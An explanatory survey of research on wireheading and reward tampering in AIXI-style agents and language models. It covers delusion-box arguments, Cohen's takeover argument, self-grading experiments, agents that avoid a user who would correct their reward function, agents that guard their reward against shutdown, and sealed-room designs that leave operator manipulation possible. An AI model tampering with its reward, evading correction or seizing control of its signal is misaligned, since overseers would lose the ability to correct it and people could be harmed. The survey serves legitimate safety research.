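Ring and Orseau's model splits the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which stands between the inner environment and the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on the observation that comes back. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything, including the maximum reward. The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as probable as their argument requires.

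They asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box. All four plan as AIXI does but have different goals.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be the probability it gives to the box working, and r its average reward without the box. Hibbard restates the argument as two bounds. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle, because the agent gets 1 if the box works and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no working box. The first amount is larger when

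P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5, using the box is certain to be better once P exceeds 2/3. For r = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so an agent that becomes sure enough of the box will use it.

Below the threshold, the bounds don't determine whether the agent uses the box, and it may still do so. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle by working and can try the box once, losing one cycle's reward if the box fails. Over m cycles, trying the box first gives an expected total reward of Pm + (1 − P) × 0.5(m − 1), compared with 0.5m for never trying it. Trying is better when m exceeds 1/P − 1. If P is 1%, this means any horizon longer than 99 cycles.

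The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each cycle of delay halves that value. Because it judges success by its observations, it can program the box to show that it has succeeded. If the false observations take one cycle and real success takes four, the box is better by Ring and Orseau's bound once P exceeds 2¹⁻⁴, or 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, which hides any part of the world that might surprise it.

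Only the knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers intended. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can't learn anything about the inner environment from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue that it would therefore not use the box consistently. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

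Hutter's comparison with drugs fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better than the reward-seeking agent. The first two have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. The reward-seeking agent has to replace only its reward, so it can leave every other observation unchanged and would still see someone coming to disconnect the box.

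Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0. With the box set to 1, the agent gets full reward in exactly the cycles when its original code is running. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. This supports the second step of the argument, from wireheading to guarding the signal, although the case is very special.

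Hibbard says these arguments are written formally but "are not complete proofs", and Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The main gap is that they assume the agent comes to believe in the box, while AIXI may never explore enough to find a box that exists. Hibbard also notes that the arguments don't depend on the universal prior. They apply to any agent that plans this way, whatever weights it gives its hypotheses, so choosing a better reference machine would not remove the problem.

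### The AIXIjs demonstration

AIXIjs, a program that runs small versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser, includes a demonstration of wireheading (Aslanides, 2016, *AIXIJS*). The agent normally searches a grid for a dispenser that gives reward. One blue tile lets it modify its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward equal to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶.

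The agent plans six cycles ahead. At first it searches for the dispenser as usual, but once the blue tile is within six steps, it stops searching and goes straight to the tile. Every action after that brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful. Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent whose goal is to maximize reward.

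The demonstration confirms the first step of the argument in a running program, and shows how a limited horizon can hide the agent's tendency to tamper with its reward. Someone who watched only the early part would see the agent searching for the dispenser. But the agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already include what the tile does. The agent therefore doesn't have to discover that tampering is possible, a step that Ring and Orseau also assumed. Nobody in the grid can restore the agent's sensors, so the demonstration doesn't test whether it would guard them.

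### How would an agent discover the signal?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would work out for itself that its reward comes from the signal. They imagine a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is always right, so the designers have apparently solved the hardest part of the problem.

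Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward could equal the number on the screen or the number the camera records. An agent that believed the first hypothesis would try to improve the world. But the agent can test the two by holding a different number on paper in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the first hypothesis and sets out to control what the camera records.

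In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the six assumptions behind the argument and explained how most of them could fail.

| Assumption | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow system that succeeds without any such hypotheses |
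| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent deliberately designed to plan otherwise |
| The camera hypothesis is not far less plausible to it than the screen hypothesis | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than any theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
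| Its actions make it possible to gain enough power to secure the signal | An agent in a sealed room with very limited outputs |
| An advanced agent can beat a less capable one if winning is possible | Opponents of nearly equal ability |

The first four assumptions lead to wireheading and the last two to danger. AIXI satisfies the first two by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and calculates the value of information. Whether the third holds depends on the reference machine. As in the exploration example, each extra bit in the camera hypothesis doubles the horizon that AIXI needs before the test is worthwhile, so the test can still be worthwhile under a longer description if the agent looks far enough ahead.

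One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the message would have to reach the agent through some physical signal too, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This is a little longer than the original hypothesis but fits all the data. Cohen thought that enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to look into it.

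The interviewers also asked why the agent would bother to take over the world if it could simply change the place in its memory where the reward is stored. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down the next day, so it would have to deal with them anyway. It would not stop once it was fairly secure, because if it could reduce the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would choose the actions that did so. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that such an agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and would leave none for people to live on.

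That conclusion is only as strong as the last two assumptions, and the argument doesn't show that any particular machine could win such a contest. The claim about what the agent would aim for is much better supported. It assumes only that the agent forms beliefs about its reward and plans to maximize it, so it applies to many agents besides AIXI.

### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

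The AI researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that the systems people train may not be agents of this kind. AIXI compares possible futures by their reward every time it acts. In much of modern reinforcement learning, by contrast, a neural network acts, and the training program receives the reward and uses it to adjust the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. This procedure doesn't require the finished network to predict reward or have it as a goal.

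Suppose engineers reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the tendencies that were active at the time, such as noticing trash and picking it up. The robot might later learn about the button that delivers the reward, but if it had come to care about putting trash in the bin, it would have no reason to press the button, because pressing it wouldn't put any trash there. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward signal and kill people in the process, but he doesn't think real training leads to agents like AIXI.

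Cohen responded to this objection on Hear This Idea with the example of an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to find out what earns points in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubted that a system could be far better than any person at obtaining reward without trying to obtain it. He granted that a system with a narrow task might pursue the task itself, in which case the third assumption fails.

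Turner's objection defeats the claim that training by reward must produce a reward maximizer. Cohen's reply makes it plausible that very general systems would have to represent something like reward, but an agent can use a score as information without valuing it above everything else. For example, people learning a new game watch the score, but most would not enjoy winning by editing it.

The training method matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly right for programs that choose actions by comparing predicted rewards, such as Monte Carlo AIXI and AIQI, which would prefer tampering once they had learned that it yields more reward. Turner's case is strongest for methods that directly adjust the behavior of a network,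 which then acts without comparing predicted rewards.

### What do language models do?

Language models often exploit badly written rewards. A model that earns reward for passing tests may write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The tests still run and report correctly, so this isn't wireheading and doesn't count against Turner's prediction about the reward signal.

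Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on progressively more serious ways of gaming a task, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. An AIXI that understood the opportunity and expected to gain from it would have taken it every time. The low rate is evidence that Claude was not mainly pursuing reward, although Claude may not have noticed the opportunity or expected the edit to work.

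*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), first released in November 2025, gave models direct control of their reward signal. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, using 100 examples of each task. In the "Control" condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score. In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade was the reward.

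Africa and Ting had proved beforehand that the best policy in the last condition is always to give the top grade. If honest work earns at most r per cycle and tampering always earns 1, tampering gains at least 1 − r, however far ahead the agent looks. This condition is like the delusion box, except that there is no uncertainty about whether tampering works.

On summaries, Llama behaved as predicted. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for both in the Control condition. In the Selfgrade condition, the models' grades on this task exceeded their external scores by about 0.92. The gap was still about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflated grades earned no reward, so overconfidence accounts for much of the inflation and control of the reward for roughly the remaining 0.37. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer,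 the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward while learning the task.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the models control the measurement. They distinguish it from exploiting a badly specified reward, as when a robot hand moved between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The distinction is unclear here, since the hand produced a misleading camera image, much as the piece of paper does in Cohen's example. Their own experiment is a clearer case of wireheading, because the number the model writes is the reward.

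However, the result doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because training strengthened whichever grades brought high reward, and high grades always did. A model with no concept of reward would have ended up giving high grades too, as Turner's account predicts. The experiment does show that tampering can arise without any desire for reward, if the opportunity is present during training and the training program rewards it. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might refrain from tampering or do it more subtly, and that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

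A more direct test would make a model choose between raising its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without raising the signal. AIXI would take the first option whenever it led to more reward in total. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a language model that reliably does the same, but he considers such a model more likely than he did in 2022. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency to pursue reward.

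## Would a different goal stop the agent from tampering?

AIXI tampers because it maximizes only the reward it receives. Several researchers have proposed giving the agent something else to maximize. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the problem with a chess-playing agent, and a variation on that example shows how the proposals differ.

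A judge scores each game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a sensor passes the score to the agent. In its current game, the agent can force a draw. It could instead set the sensor to report 1 whatever happens, but doing so would make it lose the game on time. A reward maximizer alters the sensor, because it would then receive a reward of 1 rather than the 0 it would get for a draw.

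### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent's utility should depend on the board instead of the sensor, much as Wei Dai had suggested ten years earlier. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model. It is rarely certain of the state, so it averages the utility over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the chess case, its model predicts that altering the sensor will change the reading and lose the game. The loss is worth −1 and the draw 0, so the agent takes the draw.

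Hibbard compares this to the way he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his beliefs about what they are doing, so he would avoid anything that made those beliefs less accurate.

An agent of this kind can also have a reason to protect its sensors. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts a bit that keeps its value for four cycles and then takes a new value at random. An agent that watches the bit is right in three cycles out of four and half the time in the other, for an average of 0.875. If it replaced what it sees with a bit of its own choosing, it would lose track of the real one and average 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

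This reason disappears if the environment is fully predictable, because an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, though it would gain nothing from false observations either. Hibbard supports the approach with two small examples but offers no theorem covering a broad class of agents.

The new difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can supply only a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and a procedure for finding something in the model that fits it. The description may fit nothing, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions. That is plausible for a chessboard, but if the procedure accepted imitations of human happiness, the problem of the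 tiny smiley faces would return.

### Learning the goal from evidence

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes agents that begin without knowing which utility function is right. The designers of a "value learner" tell it what counts as evidence. The agent scores each possible future history by averaging the utilities that the candidate functions give it, weighting each function by how probable it would be given that history. It then takes the action with the highest expected score.

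The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent has to use its future probabilities. A drone must deliver a sandwich to your home or your office, and initially gives each a 0.5 probability of being right. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where you are subtracts 0.05. Guessing is worth 0.5. Finding out first is worth 0.95 if the drone uses the probabilities it will have afterwards, but only 0.45 if it uses its present ones, because either destination is then still worth 0.5.

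Using future probabilities also lets the agent cheat. Suppose the chess agent's opponent is a child, and the agent doesn't know whether the judge wants it to win or to let the child win. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the ordinary scores and 1/3 to reversed scores, under which a loss earns 1. A draw is worth 0 either way. If the designers' rule accepts every sensor reading as evidence, a reading of 1 after a loss proves that the scores are reversed. The agent therefore alters the sensor to read 1 and loses on time, because it will then be certain that losing was right and count the result as worth 1.

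If the rule instead ignores readings from an altered sensor, the probabilities don't change. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent takes the draw. Such a rule is possible because the history includes the agent's actions, but the designers would have to recognize every series of movements that could corrupt a reading. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when agents have a reason to manipulate what they learn about values, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

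*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing any such design by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. An agent that sorts pictures might press it if its evidence comes from people and the button could make them approve of easier work. To prevent this, the post proposes that the agent predict its future evidence with a model in which its actions can't influence what people tell it. The model is false, but using it removes the agent's reason to press the button.

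The post also points out that the candidates' utilities and their probabilities in Dewey's agent both depend only on the history, so the probability-weighted average of the utilities is a single fixed function of the history. The designers have therefore settled the whole goal in advance through the evidence rule, even though they didn't have to write it out. Practical shortcuts can also undermine this design. An agent that looks only a fixed distance ahead may want to bind its later selves to its present deadline. The post compares it to a pleasure-seeker who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years this person would start worrying about repayment, so the best plan today includes preventing that worry.

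### A condition on the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could train with rewards, like AIXI, but that would treat each reward as evidence about the right utility function. They call this value reinforcement learning. Without a further restriction, the agent assigns every action exactly the value that a reward maximizer would, so the new goal does nothing to prevent tampering.

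The restriction compares two probabilities for each possible reading r in each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r, according to the agent's model of the world. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of the state, according to the agent's beliefs about the candidate utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reading and every state that the action might lead to.

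After an honest loss to the child, the agent expects a reading of 1 with probability 1/3, which is the probability that the scores are reversed. B and C are both 1/3, so the condition permits this. If the agent sets the sensor to 1, B is 1 but C is still 1/3, so the condition forbids that action. Of the permitted actions, losing honestly is worth −1/3 and drawing is worth 0, so the agent draws.

Everitt and Hutter proved that under this condition the value of an action a reduces to

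V(a) = Σ(s, u) B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the present probability of utility function u. The reading no longer appears. The reason is that honest evidence can't be expected to favor one side. After an honest loss, the agent has a 2/3 chance of learning that the scores are ordinary and a 1/3 chance of learning that they are reversed, so its average future probability for reversed scores is still 1/3. It can learn from the reading it gets, but it can't plan to learn the convenient answer. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge. Deciding to look inside tells you nothing about whether there is milk, although seeing the milk does. Altering the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

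They tested the design in a toy world with five situations, four sensor settings and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose the setting that fixed the sensor at the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent accurately inferred the candidates' probabilities, and under most experimental settings, all its permitted actions left the sensor accurate.

The condition doesn't exclude every altered sensor. If ordinary and reversed scores were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would meet it, and the agent would learn the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to make this swap. Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it, which is reasonable if altering it takes effort.

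Their other assumptions are more demanding. The agent takes one action and receives one reward, so the theorem doesn't cover agents like AIXI that act over many steps. At least one action must meet the condition, and B and C must agree whenever the sensor is honest. Designers could calculate C from B using a few states in which they know the sensor is honest, and two such states were enough in the toy world. Nobody had shown how to do this with priors as broad as Solomonoff's. Designers must also choose the candidates carefully, because some utility functions directly favor an altered sensor.

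### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can corrupt the information that the program receives.

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for tampering with the reward function. The agent predicts future states and scores them with its current reward function, even if a different one will be running by then. Suppose the chess agent could rewrite its scoring program to always return 1, but would lose the game by doing so. The current program scores a loss as −1, which is worse than a draw, so the agent would leave the program alone and draw.

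Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to examine what the agent does when people want to correct its program. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks. Visiting a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the reward for each object. An ordinary reward maximizer uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects everything. An agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later behavior, doesn't tamper to get easy reward. But it also avoids the user, so the mistake remains and the agent collects rocks.

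The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no incentive to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it also won't protect a good reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues' result for this agent requires that the reward function score only states of the world, and that it affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. The result for the agent that resists correction also requires that the reward function contain no information about how the world will change.

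Neither version protects the sensor. If the present program scores the game from the sensor's reading, it will score an altered reading as a win, so the agent will alter the sensor. Everitt and colleagues give two remedies. The program could examine the whole history and reward the agent only for following a correct course of action, but anyone who could write such a program could usually program the behavior directly. Or it could score the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposed. The program must then be able to read those beliefs even after the agent's model changes. For example, if one model stores 90% confidence in a win as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor stores it as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged program would reward the opposite result.

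The table shows how each design values the two options in the chess case. The learning agents face the child and are unsure of the scores.

| Design | Draw | Alter the sensor and lose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0 | 1 | Alters it |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | 0 | −1 | Draws |
| Dewey's learner, trusting all readings | 0 | 1 | Alters it |
| Dewey's learner, ignoring altered readings | 0 | −1/3 | Draws |
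| Value reinforcement learning with the condition | 0 | Forbidden | Draws |
| Present reward function, scoring readings | 0 | 1 | Alters it |
| Present reward function, scoring beliefs | 0 | −1 | Draws |

Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that learn the intended reward function from data people provide. Under similar assumptions, such an agent would want to influence the data only to make them more informative. That is much better than wanting to falsify the data, but it could still lead the agent to interrogate people by force. Everitt and colleagues do not settle how to specify a good reward function.

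### A sealed room

Africa and Ting argue that addressing wireheading requires systems that don't control their reward signals and can't come to control them. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, takes this kind of approach. Their agent still maximizes reward, but its situation is meant to make power over the outside world useless to it.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining cycles earn 0. The episode's rewards are therefore fixed before the operator can do anything outside the room.

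In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions, which lets the agent learn without dangerous experiments. The mentor takes over less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses.

They noticed a gap in the argument for safety. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the computer's memory finally holds, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has altered the memory before, both hypotheses fit all the data, as with the screen and the camera in Cohen's later example.

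To deal with this, the agent's prior penalizes hypotheses for the memory they use to predict events during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number β between 0 and 1. The hope is that a dangerous hypothesis, in which the outside world affects the current episode's reward, needs more memory than one that covers only the room, because it has to represent more things. If the dangerous hypothesis needs 20 extra units, its weight falls by a factor of about a million when β is 1/2, and by a factor of 10²⁰ when β is 1/10.

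In the theorem, a hypothesis is benign if its reward doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent will, from some episode onwards, plan only with benign hypotheses approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for the last assumption is slight. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, and they describe this result as a proof of concept.

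The theorem doesn't establish when the safe period begins, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for confidence about the time before it. They argue that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it understands the outside world, which it never sees directly. A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely, but it also lowers the starting weight of the true hypothesis relative to hypotheses that use less memory, so the agent may need more data to find it.

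The room also leaves the agent free to tamper with the operator. In the chess case, it couldn't reach the sensor, but it would gain by persuading the operator to type 1 after a loss. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, the agent has a reason to produce a convincing one, whether or not it is correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't regard this as dangerous, because people could discover the mistakes and ask the agent to criticize its own proposals. They also argue that the operator can make any threat from the agent empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. That defense depends on the operator remaining firm against an agent that may be far better at persuasion than any person.

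The approach also limits what the agent can be used for, because the agent has no incentive to pursue anything that takes longer than an episode.

### AIXI with any utility function

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with any suitable utility function u on histories, while keeping the universal prior. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of u. Its percepts no longer have to include a reward. AIXI is the special case in which u adds up the discounted rewards.

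A suitable utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that once the early part of a history is fixed, the distant future can change its utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can claim a prize once, and claiming it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Claiming it one cycle later always gives slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They proved that a continuous function always has an optimal policy. They also had to decide how to treat the universal prior's missing probability, which some researchers interpret as a chance of death.

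The extension allows better goals but does not supply one. A function that adds up sensor readings would still lead the chess agent to alter the sensor. A function that gives no credit after the agent touches the sensor would prevent that, but its designer would have to identify every history in which the readings are false, which is what Dewey's evidence rule requires of designers.

Histories also contain only actions and percepts, while people usually care about the world that produces the percepts. Two programs might predict the same percepts after every possible action, one by simulating a chessboard and the other by simulating only the sensor. A utility function on histories gives both the same value, and no observation could tell the agent which one is true. A goal about the board would have to refer to the inside of the programs, as Hibbard's utility functions refer to the inside of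 a model. But AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and nothing in them marks which part represents the board. Someone would still have to write a description that identifies that part in each program that has one, and decide what the goal means in the programs that don't.

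## Can AIXI understand that it has a body and can die?

A different utility function would change AIXI's goal, but AIXI would still treat itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this separation with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing that happens in the game can damage his brain. AIXI treats its whole world like such a game, even though a falling anvil could crush any computer that ran an approximation of AIXI.

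### The boundary in the equation

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. A program in the AIXI equation can describe a robot's arm, wiring and memory chips, because these affect the percepts, but it can't change how AIXI will choose its actions. The equation fixes that separately, by taking a maximum over actions at every cycle up to the horizon. If AIXI considers an action that would damage its processor, it assumes the same maximization will still choose its actions afterwards.

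Suppose a robot running AIXI has ten cycles left. In each cycle, it can pull a left lever for a reward of 1 or a right lever for a reward of 0. In the first cycle, it can instead hit its own processor with a hammer for a reward of 2, after which the processor picks levers at random. Pulling the left lever ten times gives a total reward of 10. Using the hammer first gives an average total of 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5. But AIXI uses the hammer because its equation calculates that total as 2 + 9 × 1 = 11, as if the robot would still pull the left lever in every later cycle.

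An accurate model of the hardware doesn't correct this. AIXI could predict exactly which transistors the hammer would break and what a sensor pointed at them would show. But these are predictions about percepts, and its calculation would still maximize over its later actions.

AIXI can still make the right decision for the wrong reason. It may favor a program in which the arm stops obeying commands after the blow and pulls levers at random. AIXI then expects a reward of 0.5 in each later cycle, so it leaves the hammer alone. It would be wrong about the cause, because the fault would lie in its choices rather than its arm, but it would predict the reward correctly. Much of the dispute about AIXI's body is about whether it would find such a program before it was too late.

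### The anvil

Rob Bensinger set out the case against AIXI in essays on LessWrong in 2014. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue that presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. In its central example, operators reward AIXI for scientific exploration and let it design its own experiments, and AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It compares the percepts it might receive afterward without seriously considering that it might receive none. For instance, if it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the anvil has smashed the camera.

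Bensinger treated AIXI's belief in its own survival as one symptom of the boundary. The other two were that AIXI cares only about its inputs, which leads it to seize control of its reward signal, and that it fails to understand self-improvement.

An obvious repair is to include programs that stop. Bensinger replied that a program that matches all the percepts so far and then stops needs an extra rule, and AIXI has no experience of stopping that would favor it. If the rule takes ten extra bits, the program has about a thousandth of the weight of one that continues. The defender in the dialogue points out that someone who has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might predict 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's percepts don't usually decline so steadily before it falls off a cliff, and are instead a complicated mixture in which every earlier punishment eventually ended.

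This is a good argument that AIXI would not expect its percepts to stop, but a reward maximizer would be just as careful if it expected a reward of 0 forever after the blow. Ordinary experience could teach it to expect this. If unplugging the camera blackens the picture and cutting a cable stops the reward, a short program that models the wires predicts that crushing them all will do both permanently.

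Bensinger considered a similar reply and answered that AIXI might draw the opposite lesson, like people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. That is possible, but a program in which damage stops being harmful once it is complete also needs an extra rule. The anvil example therefore shows only that AIXI might destroy itself.

### Upgrades and binding promises

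The boundary between agent and environment also affects how an agent values upgrades to itself. Suppose an approximation of AIXI makes many mistakes and earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle. Installing a faster processor would take five cycles, during which it would earn nothing, and afterwards it would earn 0.9 per cycle. Over 100 cycles, it would earn 95 × 0.9 = 85.5 with the upgrade and 60 without it. But if it evaluates plans as AIXI does, it assumes it will choose perfectly with either processor. If perfect choices earn 1 per cycle, it values upgrading at 95 and not upgrading at 100, so it rejects the upgrade.

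This fault matters only for approximations of AIXI, because AIXI itself already has unlimited computing power and has no use for an upgrade. Engineers could reward an approximation for upgrading itself. Bensinger objected that it would then learn which changes please the engineers, but would still not understand that a change could improve its later choices.

Nate Soares looked for a case in which an agent needs to change its code for some other reason. He used Botworld, a simulated world for studying robots that can modify themselves. In his game, one robot will trade only if the other first rewrites its own program so that it has to carry out its side of the trade. If AIXItl starts with cargo worth 1 and could exchange it for cargo worth 10, it keeps the cargo worth 1 because it can't change its own program, while a robot that can make the change gets the cargo worth 10.

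Some readers suggested letting AIXItl's output rewrite its own code. Soares answered that after the first rewrite the machine would no longer be AIXItl, and nobody could say whether it would still have a model of its environment. Another proposal was to let AIXItl write programs for the robot and restore AIXItl from a backup after each program ran. AIXItl could then write the promise into the robot's code, although a partner who also inspected the backup might refuse to trade.

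Soares accepted that some variant might win. He claimed only that AIXItl loses its advantage over other programs of limited length and running time once it runs inside the world. The game supports that claim, but it doesn't show that another general method would do better, because someone who knew the rules wrote the winning program.

### Can people teach AIXI to be careful?

A trainer could reduce AIXI's reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. AIXI would learn to avoid these things without understanding death. Children learn partly this way too. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* commented that their children would have died or been seriously injured without constant supervision. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies. These cases suggest that pain and supervision help keep people from dropping anvils on their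 heads, whereas Bensinger thought people avoid this because they see themselves as part of the world.

This training is less reliable against dangers that come without warning. AIXI learns to predict when its trainers will punish it, so it has no reason to avoid a danger they don't recognize. It may also notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button, and go to the cliff's edge when nobody is there to press it.

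The punishments may also be too small. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, has 1,000 cycles left and assigns a 1% chance to receiving 1 per cycle at the bottom of the cliff. If it expects that jumping would otherwise leave its reward unchanged, the expected gain from jumping is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, so an expected punishment of 3 would not stop it. With a million cycles left, the expected gain would be 5,000. Bensinger concluded that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect.

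The defender in his dialogue also proposes an internal scanner that moves over the machine's transistors and reports their states. The scanner alone lets AIXI predict what a smashed chip would look like, but not that smashing it would be bad. It becomes more useful if engineers also make small, reversible changes, such as holding a magnet to a component so that AIXI sees its arm slow down. AIXI could then learn that damage to the chips affects what its body does. Bensinger pointed out that this fails if the tampering also makes AIXI forget that it happened.

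An anonymous AIXI specialist who responded to Bensinger denied that an agent must be among its own hypotheses to deal with such problems. The program with the disobedient arm supports this view, because it leads to the right decision without any model of AIXI. The specialist also objected that Bensinger was discussing an agent but citing guarantees about prediction. The objection is fair but doesn't help AIXI much, because those guarantees don't cover actions AIXI has never taken, such as dropping an anvil on itself.

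Cole Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time. Hutter insisted that AIXI wouldn't drop it, since people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly managed fine. They eventually discovered that they had in mind different versions of AIXI, which differ in what AIXI does after something has made it take an action it would not have chosen.

Suppose engineers briefly disturb the robot's processor, causing it to pull the right lever, which gives a reward of 0. One version reads the record of its actions and sees that it pulled the right lever and got 0, which is what that lever always gives, so it learns nothing about the disturbance. The other version ignores the record and recalculates what it would have chosen. It finds that it would have pulled the left lever, but its camera showed the arm pulling the right one, so something must have changed its action.

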